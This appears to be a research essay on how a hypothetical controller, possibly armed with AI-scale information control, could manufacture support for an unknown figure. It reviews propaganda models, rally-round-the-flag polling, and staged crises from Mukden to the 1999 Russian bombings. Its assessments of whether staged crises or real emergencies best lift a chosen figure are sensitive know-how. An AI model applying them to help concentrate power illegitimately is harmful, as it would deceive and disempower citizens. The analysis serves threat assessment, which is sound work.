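Guriev and Treisman suggest that elections can "distill popularity into legitimacy" once manipulation has raised a ruler's reputation. This process is close to the last two steps a controller needs, but their model does not represent it. The public in the model keeps a ruler because it thinks he is competent and would remove him if it learned otherwise, so he has only specific support. There is limited evidence on whether manipulation produces more durable support. In a review of the field, *Information Control in Autocracies*, Talgatova (2026) concludes that researchers do not yet definitively understand the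 long-term effects of manipulation on public opinion.

### When people wait for others to act

People may also leave a ruler they believe is incompetent in power, because protest is dangerous and achieves little unless many others join in. Edmond's *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013) models this situation. In the model, a regime falls if enough citizens rise against it, but each citizen has only imperfect information about how large an uprising it could resist. Citizens know that the regime can use propaganda to look stronger than it is. But as Little describes the mechanism, weaker regimes manipulate more to pass for stronger ones, and citizens cannot fully tell the two apart.

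*Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) presents a related model, in which a regime's strength can be thought of as the share of the population whose attack it could withstand. If nobody spreads propaganda and joining a revolt costs a citizen 0.6 of what a successful revolt would be worth, the model implies that the regime falls when its strength is below 0.4. If 10% of citizens are committed opponents who will attack whatever happens, that threshold rises to 0.46. A regime that could withstand 43% of the population would therefore survive without the committed opponents and fall with them, even though the other 90% like it no less. Those citizens join more readily because they expect more people to take part. Propaganda that makes the regime look strong discourages them from joining by lowering the turnout they expect.

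Edmond found that giving citizens more sources of information makes a regime easier to overthrow, unless there are strong economies of scale in controlling information. Such economies exist if the cost per outlet falls sharply as the regime controls more outlets. Human censors who must read every newspaper probably gain little from scale, but a single AI system that wrote, ranked or filtered material for thousands of outlets might gain a great deal. In that case, the number of websites and channels in a country would be a poor guide to how well its citizens were protected from manipulation.

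A controller could use this kind of manipulation to discourage resistance while a figure took power. It would not convince anyone that the figure had a right to rule, because people would be staying home out of fear that a revolt would fail.

Lukyanov and Makhmudova also add an opposition leader who spreads counter-propaganda. They find that a regime on the point of collapse gives up propaganda because staying in power is by then worth almost nothing to it, while the opposition still campaigns because it has a lot to gain. When the regime is very strong or very weak, neither side campaigns. The model assumes that citizens take every message at face value, which the researchers admit may overstate the power of propaganda. Under this assumption, competition also teaches citizens nothing, because equal efforts cancel out and leave them knowing exactly as much as if neither side had campaigned.

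### Rival persuaders

Rival persuaders can do more than cancel each other out if citizens understand what each side is doing. American free speech law and media ownership rules rest partly on the idea that competition between persuaders informs the public. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) examines this idea and finds that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general. The public is sure to learn at least as much as it would if the persuaders colluded only if, roughly, each persuader can act alone to add to whatever the others reveal and so produce any more informative result.

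Suppose the figure whom voters give a 0.3 chance of being competent also faces an opponent, who wants the figure to lose and can investigate as thoroughly as the controller. After the controller's slanted report clears the figure, voters raise that chance to 0.5. The opponent can then publish a further test that exposes some of the incompetent figures whom the report had cleared. If that test left voters slightly below 0.5, the controller would want to add more evidence. Only full disclosure leaves neither side with a reason to add more, and it lowers the figure's chance of winning support from 60% to 30%.

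An opponent without access to the evidence cannot do this. In the power-cut case, only the plotters know that the crisis was staged, so a large advertising budget does not help a rival candidate prove it. Having several senders does not help either if they all want the same person to win.

Having more senders does help when they are equals with competing interests. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models senders who each reveal information about the quality of their own proposal in the hope of being chosen. As the number of senders grows, each reveals more, and with infinitely many they reveal everything. In Wu and Ye's experiment, two competing senders who published one after the other also revealed more in total than a single sender did. But the 2020 model assumes that the senders are symmetric, and in Kastner's story they are not. Sharing AI capabilities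 widely, as Forethought recommends, would make them more equal, though it would not help with evidence that only the controller holds.

Competition might also change the kind of support a controller wants to build. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs a majority for whichever policy it prefers, but may prefer the opposite policy later. Shifting opinion is costly, and the cost rises faster than the size of the shift. Suppose 70% of the public support the policy the elite wants today, and there is an even chance that it will want the opposite tomorrow. If the cost rises with the square of the shift, and getting its way is worth enough to the elite, the cheapest plan is to lower support to about 63% now. That still gives the elite its majority today, and a later reversal would take a shift of about 13 points instead of 20.

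In this model, an elite without rivals never moves opinion away from an even split and often moves it closer. Cheaper persuasion makes this shift faster. When two opposed elites alternate in power, each also has a reason to push opinion so far to one side that the other elite cannot easily reverse it. Cheaper persuasion can then make a society either more divided or more united.

Kunievsky's model is about policies, but a similar logic could apply to leaders. A controller with no serious rival, who might want to replace the leader one day, would have little reason to make the public deeply attached to that leader. A controller who feared a rival would have more reason to seek broad and lasting acceptance of the leader. The model assumes that persuasion works but takes resources, and only measurements of real audiences can show how much it takes.

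## Opinion polls and elections after real crises

In 1970 the political scientist John Mueller described how American presidents rose in the polls for a while after certain events, as if the public were rallying round the flag. He counted only events that were international, involved the United States and particularly its president, and were "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused". Researchers have since looked for the same effect in other countries, and after terrorist attacks, floods and epidemics.

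The largest rise in approval followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The polling company Gallup found that 51% of Americans approved of George W. Bush a few days before the attacks. The figure was 86% by 15 September and 90% a week later, after he had addressed Congress. His father's approval rose from 64% to 82% when the Gulf War began in 1991 and reached 89% when it ended. Jimmy Carter's approval rose 26 points after Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, according to *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026).

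Large rallies in presidential approval are rare. Morris (2026), in *I graphed every president's approval rating during "rally around the flag" events*, found only three conflicts from the Second World War onwards that clearly raised a president's net approval by ten points or more: the Gulf War (29 points), the Second World War (19) and the Iraq war (17). Net approval is the share who approve minus the share who disapprove, so a person who switches from disapproving to approving counts twice. The 17-point rise over Iraq could therefore mean that fewer than 9% of Americans changed their minds.

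Rallies also fade. John F. Kennedy's approval rose from 61% to 76% after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and was back at 61% by the following June. The elder Bush had lost his whole gain by October 1991, and Carter lost his within a year. The younger Bush's rally was unusually long-lasting too, with 68% of Americans still approving of him in November 2002.

### Why people rally

One explanation is patriotism. An outside threat makes people feel more loyal to their country, and they treat the leader as its representative rather than a party politician. The polls of September 2001 fit this explanation well. Gallup found record approval of Congress, high confidence in other leaders and agencies, and a more positive view of the economy. Congress could hardly have earned a record rating in two weeks, so people were probably not rewarding performance. If so, this kind of rally benefits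 whoever is in office, and a chosen figure who is not yet in office might gain nothing.

A second explanation is that the public thinks better of the leader because it hears a one-sided discussion. Early in a crisis, opposition politicians usually hold back from criticising the government, and the government controls most of the information. If this is right, a rally should end when the opposition starts criticising again. The two explanations are compatible, and *The Rally Round the Flag Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*, a review of the research, treats both as helpful in explaining why rallies start and taper off.

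Researchers have also studied emotion, with less clear results. In *Rallying around the leader in times of crises*, Lehrer, Bahnsen and colleagues (2025) separated perceived threat, a judgement about how dangerous a crisis is, from anxiety, which is a feeling. Many earlier studies had combined the two. The researchers expected threat to raise a leader's approval and anxiety to lower it, because people in a bad mood tend to judge whatever they are thinking about more harshly.

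The researchers tested this using 32,187 interviews with a panel of 3,680 Germans, who were surveyed repeatedly between March and July 2020, during and after the first wave of COVID-19. Respondents rated their satisfaction with Chancellor Angela Merkel on an 11-point scale and reported how far they saw the pandemic as a personal threat and how worried and nervous they felt. The researchers compared each person's answers with their own answers at other times, so lasting differences between people, such as party loyalty, could not produce the result.

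Going from no perceived threat to the maximum was associated with a rise of about 0.5 points in approval of Merkel, and going from no anxiety to severe anxiety with a fall of about 0.4. People who felt more threatened also tended to feel more anxious (a fairly weak correlation of 0.31), so the two effects would have partly cancelled out in many people. Lehrer and colleagues also checked whether opinions of Merkel shaped people's fears, and found no sign that pre-pandemic views of her or her government did.

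These are small effects for such large changes in feeling. The surveys started after Merkel's approval had risen sharply, so they missed the strongest part of the rally and cannot explain its size. After September 2001, anxious Americans supported Bush less than others did, and the researchers who found this thought anxious people disliked the risk of military action. The finding about anxiety in Merkel's case helps test that explanation, because anxiety lowered her approval even though her government was extremely cautious.

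*Rally Round the Flag Effect in Territorial Disputes*, by contrast, used two survey experiments in Japan to study reactions to the country's disputes with China and found no support for an emotional rally. Conservatives did not change their view of their conservative prime minister, while liberals who felt threatened became more supportive of him. But the gain among liberals disappeared when participants saw an image that emphasised his role as supreme commander of the defence forces. A show of strength may therefore put off the people a leader most needs to win over in a crisis.

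### What happens after an ordinary crisis

Famous rallies are a poor guide to what usually happens, because few people remember the crises after which nothing changed. The Loop's *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders* describes a better method. When an unexpected event happens during a large survey, researchers can compare the people interviewed just before it with those interviewed just after. The attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris, for instance, happened during the fieldwork of the European Social Survey. Researchers who studied jihadist attacks this way seldom found a rise in trust. However, the method depends on chance timing, and they could not tell whether the 2016 truck attack in Nice had the same effect as the Paris attack.

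Seo and Horiuchi (2022), in *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, used a natural-experiment design to study 46 militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They analysed 34,118 survey responses from 27 countries. On average, the disputes lowered approval of national leaders. Some circumstances softened the backlash, but Seo and Horiuchi conclude that leaders cannot rely on such disputes to make them popular.

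The negative average makes provoking a real crisis look like a worse gamble than it does in the formal models, where the possible rise and fall in voters' belief balance out. It suggests that voters also hold the dispute itself against the leader. But many militarised disputes are minor, so an average over 46 of them is weak evidence about the effect of an event on the scale of September 2001. There are also exceptions. *Do Korean-Japanese Historical Disputes Generate Rally Effects?* found that crises with Japan over historical grievances, including the ownership of a group of islands, raised the ratings of South Korean leaders.

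There is much more research on terrorism. In *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes*, Godefroidt combined the results of 326 studies carried out between 1985 and 2020, with more than 400,000 respondents in about 30 countries. She converted each result into a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The average correlation between terrorism and rally attitudes, such as trust in leaders and attachment to the nation, was 0.09.

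Godefroidt illustrates the size of these effects using a 0-to-100 scale on which people rate their feelings about a party. Terrorism's correlation with conservative attitudes was 0.13, which she translates into a shift of about 7 points for someone who starts at 50. By the same calculation, the rally figure corresponds to a shift of about 5 points.

Even that average depends heavily on one event:

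| Studies of rally attitudes | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| About 11 September 2001 | 0.22 |
| Not about 11 September 2001 | 0.06 |
| Conducted in the United States | 0.16 |
| Conducted in Israel | 0.00 |
| Conducted in other countries | 0.05 |

Effects were especially large when researchers asked about Bush himself, and Godefroidt suggests that much of what looks like a general rally may be a rally around him. The true average effect could be lower still, because she found signs of publication bias in the rally studies, which usually means that studies with weak results are missing. Many of the studies also only compared people who were more worried about terrorism with people who were less worried, which cannot establish that terrorism changed anyone's mind. Only seven of the 326 studies came from outside the West, so there is little evidence from the countries that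 suffer most from terrorism.

Terrorism was more strongly linked to conservatism and hostility towards outsiders than to support for leaders. The choice of figure therefore matters, because a security crisis might help a hard-line candidate even when it doesn't increase support for the government, and it might hurt a candidate with a gentler reputation.

### The Iran war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel launched a full-scale attack on Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In the *New York Times* polling average, President Donald Trump's approval was 41% just before the attack and had fallen to 39% by 7 April, when the two sides announced a ceasefire. In mid-August it was five points below its pre-war level.

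Ramsay and Gallagher reviewed American polls from the first two months of the war for a rally hidden by the headline figures. Support for the war peaked in the first days, when one poll showed the public evenly split and others put approval at 41% to 44%. It then fell into the thirties, and one pollster had it at 31% by 20 April. They caution that other unpopular policies, including tariffs and violence against people protesting over immigration enforcement, make it impossible to isolate the war's effect on Trump's overall approval, but a large rally would have been hard to miss.

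News reports mostly attributed the war's unpopularity to fuel prices, which rose after Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a route for much of the world's oil. The price rise probably helps explain why support kept falling, but not why it started so low. In a CNN poll that finished on 1 March, the day after the attack, most people already disapproved.

Polarisation explains more, because people who already approve of a president cannot rally to him, so a rally has to come from independents and opponents. Cassier's *The myth of rally round the flag* describes a May poll in which 90% of Democrats disapproved of Trump's handling of the war, while 73% of Republicans approved. Many Americans seem to have judged the war by what they already thought of him. When pollsters asked in March how far they trusted his decisions on nuclear weapons, on military force abroad and on relations with adversaries,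 the answers to all three were almost identical. Trump's approval had also risen only slightly at the start of the pandemic in 2020, when several European leaders became much more popular.

Yet party loyalty cannot easily explain the views of independents, who disapproved of Trump's handling of the war by 62% to 23%. The lack of preparation may have mattered more to them. The attack surprised the public. At the outset, only 27% thought the United States had tried hard enough at diplomacy, and 60% thought Trump had no clear plan. A week later, 62% said the administration had not clearly explained its reasons. Before the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, by contrast, presidents had argued their case for months and Congress had voted to authorise force. Those wars are two of the three conflicts on Morris's list. The third, the Second World War, began for Americans with the attack on Pearl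 Harbor.

People also have to believe that the leader is protecting them from the danger. In early March 61% of Americans agreed that Iran was a real threat to national security, but 59% said it had not been an imminent military threat. Only 34% expected the war to make the country safer, while 47% expected it to make the country less safe. In Weber's account of charisma, a sign works only if followers recognise it as one. Even the killing of Khamenei, a dramatic early success, divided people almost evenly, with 48% calling the killings of Iranian leaders justified and 43% disagreeing.

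The opposition also spoke out. Members of Congress introduced a resolution to restrict further military action without their approval, although Ramsay and Gallagher point out that leading Democrats avoided proposing an alternative policy. Democrats gained little trust from the war. In a late-April poll on which party would handle Iran better, 34% chose the Democrats, 32% the Republicans and 29% neither.

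One case is not enough to tell which of these causes mattered most. If it was polarisation, hardly any crisis would raise an American president's approval much at present. If it was poor preparation, a controller might still gain support from a crisis that the public had been led to expect and that seemed to come from outside.

### Canada and the newcomer

In Canada, an outside threat did help a government and its new leader. For most of 2024 the Conservatives looked certain to win the next election. They had held a double-digit lead since mid-2023, and the Liberal prime minister, Justin Trudeau, was deeply unpopular. In January 2025 Trudeau announced his resignation. Trump, who took office two weeks later, threatened heavy tariffs on Canadian goods and repeatedly said Canada should become the 51st American state.

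By early March, according to the BBC's *How Trump's threats have changed everything about Canada's politics* (2025), the Liberals had climbed 10 points since January to slightly over 30%, with the Conservatives at about 40%. Mark Carney, the favourite to replace Trudeau, had run the central banks of both Canada and England but had never held elected office. He became party leader and prime minister that month. In April the Liberals won the election but fell just short of a majority.

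The threat and the leader had changed at almost the same time, and either could have revived the party. The best evidence that the threat helped is Trudeau's own approval rating, which rose by 12 points between December and early March. The arrival of a new leader cannot have made people like Trudeau's work more, but some of the rise may be due to his departure, since voters often soften towards a politician who is leaving. Mexico is a useful comparison because it also faced American tariffs but kept the same leader, President Claudia Sheinbaum, whose approval rose to about 80%.

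But the threat alone might not have saved the Liberals. Polls still found that many Canadians wanted a change of leadership. Carney gave them a new prime minister from the same party, and his experience with the 2008 financial crisis and Brexit suited the moment. An Angus Reid poll found that Canadians thought him better equipped than the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, to deal with Trump on tariffs and trade. Had Trudeau stayed, the Liberals might have recovered less and still lost. Polls can't settle this, because no election was held under the threat with Trudeau still leading the party.

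The crisis also changed the main issue in the election. Poilievre had campaigned effectively on housing, crime and the cost of living, and on the slogan "Canada is Broken". He was no less capable of dealing with housing than before, but people were now more worried about the country's survival. The slogan risked sounding unpatriotic, and he replaced it with "Canada First". Liberals advertised his resemblance to Trump.

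Of this section's cases, Canada is the closest to what a controller would want, because Mark Carney, who had never stood for election, went from outside politics to the head of an elected government within months. Vladimir Putin's rise in Russia in 1999 was similarly fast, but in a far less free system. Carney's reputation, however, was real and took decades to build. He also inherited a governing party, so he could benefit from a rally that might not have helped an outsider with the same record. And the threat came from a foreign president whom no Canadian controlled.

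### Do rallies become votes?

High approval during a crisis does not guarantee victory in the next election. Winston Churchill's approval never fell below 78% during his wartime premiership, yet his party lost the 1945 election heavily. Voters admired him but associated the Conservatives with unemployment and the appeasement of Hitler. George H. W. Bush lost in 1992, about a year and a half after his approval peaked at 89%. In autocracies, approval is hard to measure because some people may not tell pollsters what they think.

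The clearest measurement of votes after a crisis comes from Germany. In August 2002 the river Elbe and its tributaries flooded on a scale that hydrologists expect once in 500 to 1,000 years. A federal election was due on 22 September, and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats were behind in the polls. Unemployment was well above the level at which he had told voters to remove him. His government sent 45,000 soldiers to the flooded areas, paid affected people €500 each within days, and set up a €7.1 billion relief fund that eventually covered 78% of the direct damage.

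Bechtel and Hainmueller, in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?*, compared the 29 electoral districts that the flood affected with the rest of the country. Between 1998 and 2002 the Social Democrats gained about 4 percentage points in the affected districts and lost about 3 elsewhere, so the researchers put the effect at roughly 7 points. This estimate assumes that, without the flood, the party's support would have changed by the same amount in both areas. The changes had been almost identical between 1994 and 1998, and support was virtually the same in both areas in July 2002, just before the flood.

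Most of the affected districts were in East Germany, so another issue that moved East Germans, most obviously Schröder's opposition to the coming war in Iraq, might have produced the same pattern. But in August about 15% of East Germans named the flood among the country's most important problems, and only about 1% named Iraq. The gains were also larger closer to the flooded rivers, even within the same state, which foreign policy would not easily explain. Turnout intentions followed the same trend in both areas, so the party seems mainly to have won over people who would have voted anyway.

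About 2 points of the 7-point advantage remained by the 2005 election, and about 1 point by 2009, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Bechtel and Hainmueller regard these figures as an upper limit on how long gratitude lasts, because the help was enormous, was easy to credit to the government, and arrived just before people voted. The flood seems to have produced specific rather than diffuse support, and that support wore off.

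Schröder's coalition kept power with 306 seats, four more than the 302 it needed. The affected districts were about a tenth of the total, so a 7-point gain there would add roughly 0.7 points nationally. That could have decided such a close election.

Of the real events in this section, the flood most resembles the imagined power cuts, because both involve a sudden emergency a month before an election and an impressive response. However, the estimated effect is narrower than a rally, because it subtracts the change in unaffected districts and so excludes any gain Schröder made across the whole country. It mostly reflects the reward from people who received help or lived near those who did. His opponent, Edmund Stoiber, also supported the relief effort but had no federal money to spend, and his party lost about 2 points in the flooded districts. Like Stoiber, a company that controlled only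 a social media platform could support a relief effort but would have no federal money to spend on it.

Some evidence suggests a wider effect on votes. Lehrer and colleagues cite research that linked higher infection numbers early in the pandemic to larger vote shares for incumbents. In Japan, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's party won a landslide in early 2026 during a diplomatic crisis with China. The crisis had increased her support, although she was already popular before it began. Where a prime minister can choose the date of an election, even a short rally in support can help the governing party win votes.

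### When a crisis lifts a leader

The cases suggest that a crisis is most likely to raise support for a leader when the danger plainly comes from outside, people believe it is real, and the leader seems to be reducing it. Bush in 2001, Carney and Schröder met these conditions, and Trump in 2026 did not. It also helps if the leader already holds office, if rivals hold back, and if enough people are still undecided about the leader for opinion to shift. These conditions come from comparing a few very different events, so they are better as a guide to what to look for than as a formula.

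Some of these conditions conflict. A crisis has to be serious enough to seem threatening, but the German panel suggests that fear itself reduces support for whoever is in charge. A controller who arranged the power cuts would need voters to take them seriously and then feel calmer fairly soon. The candidate would also need to be seen helping to end the cuts, but a candidate outside government might be unable to send soldiers or pay relief.

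The size of the crisis is probably the greatest obstacle. The review *The Rally Round the Flag Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force* concludes that a leader will gain little unless the crisis is exceptionally dramatic, on the scale of an all-out war. A larger event takes more people to arrange and is harder to keep secret. This may partly explain why decades of research into whether leaders start conflicts to gain popularity have produced results that the same review describes as inconsistent and inconclusive.

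A patient controller might do better to wait for a real crisis than to manufacture one. Nobody had to cause the flood in Germany or provoke Trump in the Canadian case. Emergencies happen often enough that a controller with a suitable political figure ready, and some influence over how the public saw the response, could use a real one. There would be no plot behind the crisis to uncover, because the controller would only have chosen the figure and influenced what people heard about the response.

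## Historical cases of staged and fabricated crises

Some plotters have created a crisis rather than wait for a real one. The clearest proof comes from two incidents used as excuses for invasion. In other cases the evidence is contested, or a leader exploited an event that someone else may have caused.

### Mukden and Gleiwitz

On 18 September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army, which guarded a railway in the Chinese region of Manchuria, set off a small bomb beside the track near Mukden (now Shenyang). It did so little damage that a train passed over the spot soon after. The army blamed Chinese soldiers, took the city by morning and occupied most of Manchuria within about five months. The government in Tokyo had not approved the plan and tried to contain the fighting, but Japanese newspapers and crowds backed the army. There were no opinion polls, so it is impossible to say how many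 people's views the incident changed.

In March 1932 the Japanese army turned Manchuria into a new state, Manchukuo, and put Puyi, the last emperor of China, at its head, though Japanese officials made the main decisions. The choice was sensible in Weber's terms, because tradition gave Puyi a claim to rule that no Japanese general had. But that claim does not seem to have convinced many of the people he was supposed to rule. A League of Nations commission led by Lord Lytton received about 1,550 letters from inhabitants, and all but two were hostile to the new state. The letter writers were not a random sample, but they wrote under an occupation that made praise much safer than criticism.

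The commission reported about a year after the explosion. It did not say who had planted the bomb, but it rejected Japan's claim of self-defence and found that no genuine independence movement had created Manchukuo. Japan left the League, and Manchukuo lasted until Japan's defeat in 1945. Participants' accounts of the plot came out after the war.

On the evening of 31 August 1939, in what became known as the Gleiwitz incident, SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station near the Polish border and broadcast a short anti-German message. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a local man with Polish sympathies whom the police had arrested the day before. Alfred Naujocks, who led the raid, described it under oath in 1945. Germany invaded Poland the morning after the raid, so the pretext had to work for only a few hours. Nine days before the raid, Hitler had told his generals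 that he would supply a propaganda reason for the war and that it did not matter whether it was plausible. Observers in Berlin found the public subdued when war began, so there is little sign that the incident produced any enthusiasm. Later in 1939, as The Conversation recounts, the Soviet Union shelled its own territory, blamed Finland and invaded.

In all these cases the plotters already commanded soldiers and had decided to attack. They needed an excuse rather than popular support. Hitler, for example, did not have to win an election. The incidents show that states do stage crises, but they are poor evidence that a staged crisis can win support for someone the public does not know.

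### The Enrile ambush and the Reichstag fire

On 22 September 1972, gunmen fired on the car of Juan Ponce Enrile, the defence minister of the Philippines. Enrile was in another car and was unhurt. President Ferdinand Marcos cited the ambush when he announced martial law the next day. His second and last permitted term was due to end in 1973, but he stayed in power until 1986.

Enrile is the main witness both for and against the claim that the ambush was staged. In February 1986, while leading the revolt that brought Marcos down, he said that it had been staged. In his 2012 memoirs, he said that it had been real. The first statement helped him break with Marcos and the second helped his reputation, so neither is strong evidence alone. The proclamation of martial law was dated 21 September, the day before the ambush, which suggests that Marcos would have gone ahead without it. There is also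 no reliable measure of public opinion. The government announced about 95% approval for a new constitution in January 1973, but many people had voted by raising their hands at public assemblies.

The Reichstag fire greatly helped Hitler, whoever started it. The German parliament building burned on 27 February 1933, four weeks after he became chancellor and six days before an election. Police arrested Marinus van der Lubbe, a Dutch communist, inside the building. The next day Hitler's government obtained an emergency decree that suspended civil liberties, and used it to arrest thousands of opponents. Most historians think van der Lubbe acted alone, though a minority argue that Nazi stormtroopers were involved.

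The Nazi share of the vote rose from 33% in November 1932 to 44% in March 1933. Fear of a communist uprising may have contributed, but so did violence against other parties and the Nazis' new control of the police and radio. The party still needed an ally for a majority. Hitler benefited most clearly from the decree, which came within a day of the Reichstag fire and did not depend on how many votes the fire won him.

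### An unknown becomes president of Russia

Russia in 1999 is the best case of an unknown figure rising to the presidency through a crisis. President Boris Yeltsin was ill and extremely unpopular, and his second term was due to end in mid-2000. He and his circle, known as "the Family", feared prosecution under a hostile successor. Yeltsin had been using the post of prime minister to try out possible heirs. Rutland recounts in *Putin's Path to Power* that he went through three prime ministers in 12 months before choosing Vladimir Putin, the head of the Federal Security Service (FSB), in August 1999. When scholars met in Washington in March 1999 to discuss likely presidential candidates, nobody mentioned Putin, even among a dozen or so long shots.

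Chechen militants had invaded the neighbouring Russian republic of Dagestan two days before Putin's appointment. Between 4 and 16 September, bombs destroyed apartment buildings in Buinaksk, Moscow and Volgodonsk and killed about 300 people. Officials blamed militants based in Chechnya. Russian aircraft began bombing Grozny, the Chechen capital, later that month, and ground troops invaded Chechnya on 1 October.

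Rutland gives the share of Russians who said they would vote for Putin as president:

| Month | Would vote for Putin | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 1999 | 2% | Putin becomes prime minister |
| September | 4% | Apartment bombings and air raids on Grozny |
| October | 21% | Ground war in Chechnya |
| November | 42% | Government clears its pension arrears |
| December | 50% | Pro-Putin party does well in parliamentary election; Yeltsin resigns |
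| January 2000 | 59% | Putin serves as acting president |

Other polls put Putin's support at different levels but show a similarly fast rise. Jamestown Foundation's *Putin's Popularity Rising in Current Polls* reported in October 1999 that one pollster had recorded a rise from 1% to 18% since August, and that a government agency had recorded a rise from 1.7% to 13.7% in a month. The foundation later reported two polls, on 20 and 21 November, that put him at 45% and 39%. His approval rating was always higher than his share of the vote in these polls. It rose from 31% in mid-August to 78% in November, according to The New York Review of Books.

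Being prime minister cannot explain most of this. Putin's predecessor, Sergei Stepashin, had held the office for three months, and polls that August gave Stepashin at most about 11% of the presidential vote.

In polls taken between 17 and 21 September, just after the last bombing, Putin's support was still between 1% and 7%. It rose steeply after the military response. This suggests that voters were rewarding what he did about the danger, not simply rallying to whoever was prime minister when they became afraid. The timing is not conclusive, however, because voters might also take a few weeks to start naming an unfamiliar politician in polls.

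### Why the rise lasted

Aleksandr Oslon, who ran the Public Opinion Foundation, a Moscow polling organisation, explained the rise in a 2001 lecture summarised in the Wilson Center's *A Pollster's Perspective on the Putin Phenomenon*. He said Putin's support stayed at 1% or 2% for about six weeks, then climbed by about 5 points a week to 49%. According to Oslon, the explosions made tens of millions of people afraid in their own homes at the same time, which no other event of the 1990s had done. Russians were also tired of politicians who seemed to perform instead of governing, and Putin's quick promises of action made them think "He is like us".

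Oslon also stressed pensions. As many as half of pensioners had been paid late, and Russians considered this the country's most important problem. The government cleared the backlog in November 1999, which Oslon thought did much to secure Putin's popularity. The presidential administration was the main funder of Oslon's foundation, so he had reason to tell a flattering story. But a separate polling centre found in October that 70% of Russians trusted Putin, so Oslon did not invent the rise in Putin's popularity.

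Rutland gives more weight to the parliamentary election of December 1999. Kremlin officials had created the Unity party three months earlier, with little programme except support for Putin. ORT, a television channel controlled by the businessman Boris Berezovsky, attacked Putin's two strongest rivals, the former prime minister Yevgeny Primakov and the mayor of Moscow, Yuri Luzhkov. NTV, an independent channel, backed the two rivals, and economists later measured its effect on the vote. Unity came second, and Primakov and Luzhkov no longer looked like Russia's next rulers.

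Yeltsin then resigned on 31 December. This made Putin acting president and brought the election forward from June to March, before setbacks in Chechnya could reduce his support. Putin granted Yeltsin immunity from prosecution, then won the election in the first round with about 53% of the vote.

Unlike governments in most of the crises in the polling studies, the Kremlin therefore controlled the timing of the vote. It also made several attempts to find a successor. Yeltsin had considered at least two younger politicians before Stepashin and Putin, but their chances had collapsed. Someone who looks only at Putin would overestimate how reliably the Kremlin could turn an official into a president.

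The war was also a gamble. In August few people expected it to be popular or successful, and Putin later said he had thought it might end his career. The share of Russians who favoured negotiations with the rebels fell from 27% in November to 19% in March, then rose to 41% in July 2000. Yet Oslon reported that faith in Putin stayed above 60% into 2001, so by then something other than the war was helping to keep him popular.

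The economy is the most likely explanation for Putin's popularity. Treisman (2011), in *Presidential Popularity in a Hybrid Regime*, used time-series data to study Russian presidents' ratings from 1991 onwards. He found that the ratings closely followed people's perceptions of the economy, which reflected real economic conditions. Wars, terrorist attacks and media manipulation also mattered, but the difference in economic conditions under Yeltsin and Putin explained most of the difference in their popularity. The Russian economy grew every year from 1999 to 2008.

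Treisman's finding fits the long run better than the autumn of 1999, when Putin's support multiplied within weeks, faster than any economic recovery works. The economy doesn't fully explain later years either. In *Putin's popularity since 2010*, Treisman (2014) found that Putin's approval fell from 79% to 63% during 2011 although perceptions of the economy were roughly stable. A reasonable reading is that the crisis made Putin president and a decade of growth kept him popular. A controller could have arranged the crisis, but hardly the growth.

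### Who planted the bombs?

Before Russians voted, some people accused Yeltsin's circle of provoking the war and perhaps blowing up the buildings. The Carnegie Endowment (2000) described this accusation that March as part of a "simple story" about why Putin won.

The most damaging evidence comes from the city of Ryazan. According to Satter's *How Putin Became President*, residents of an apartment block reported suspicious people on the evening of 22 September, and police found three sacks in the basement, connected to a detonator and a timer. A gas analyser indicated hexogen, a military explosive. Police traced a suspicious telephone call to the FSB, and when they arrested the suspects, the men showed FSB identification. Moscow ordered their release. On 24 September the interior minister announced that police had foiled a terrorist attack. Then the FSB's director, Nikolai Patrushev, said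 the incident had been a training exercise and the sacks held sugar.

In June, before the bombings, two foreign correspondents wrote about possible state terrorism, and in July a Russian journalist described a Kremlin plan to cause chaos in Moscow. The FSB first said that the Moscow bombs contained hexogen, which was under strict state control, and later denied it. Courts tried most of the accused behind closed doors. Gunmen killed one member of an unofficial commission of inquiry, another died suddenly, and the commission's lawyer went to prison. The historian John Dunlop argued from such evidence that the authorities were complicit. His reviewer in The New York Review of Books agreed, though she doubted that Yeltsin's inner circle would have specifically ordered the bombing of apartment buildings.

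Royce (2025) argues the opposite in *The Invalidity of the 1999 Russia Bombings Conspiracy Theory*. He contends that the government had more to lose than to gain from such a plot, that the plot would very probably have unravelled, and that the evidence is overwhelmingly against a real bomb at Ryazan. Other sceptics add that the invasion of Dagestan already gave Russia a reason for war, and that one or two bombs would have been enough, while each further bomb increased the risk of discovery. The July article is also a poor match for what happened, since the plan it described involved attacks on government buildings, kidnappings and gang warfare.

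There are other suspects. Russian courts convicted several men from the North Caucasus, two of whom admitted part of the charges, although Dunlop reports that investigators used force to extract confessions in one of the cases. Hexogen was reportedly easy to obtain in Dagestan. A caller who claimed to represent a "Dagestan Liberation Army" said that the attacks were retribution. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the Chechen commander Shamil Basaev linked the bombings to Russian attacks on Dagestani villages in one interview, but denied in another that Islamic fighters were involved. Some of the accusers also had their own motives. Berezovsky, who had helped Putin rise, fell out with him and fled abroad in 2000, then publicised the case against the FSB. The Wilson Center's *Foiled Attack or Failed Exercise?* reports that at a discussion of a film about Ryazan, the analyst Sergei Markov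 called it an example of Berezovsky's psychological warfare.

It remains unclear who was behind the bombings. The Ryazan incident is hard to explain as an ordinary exercise because the interior minister apparently knew nothing about it. But the FSB removed the sacks, so independent experts could not test them again. Even if FSB officers planted something there, they might have meant to "discover" it and take the credit, so it would not establish who bombed the other buildings.

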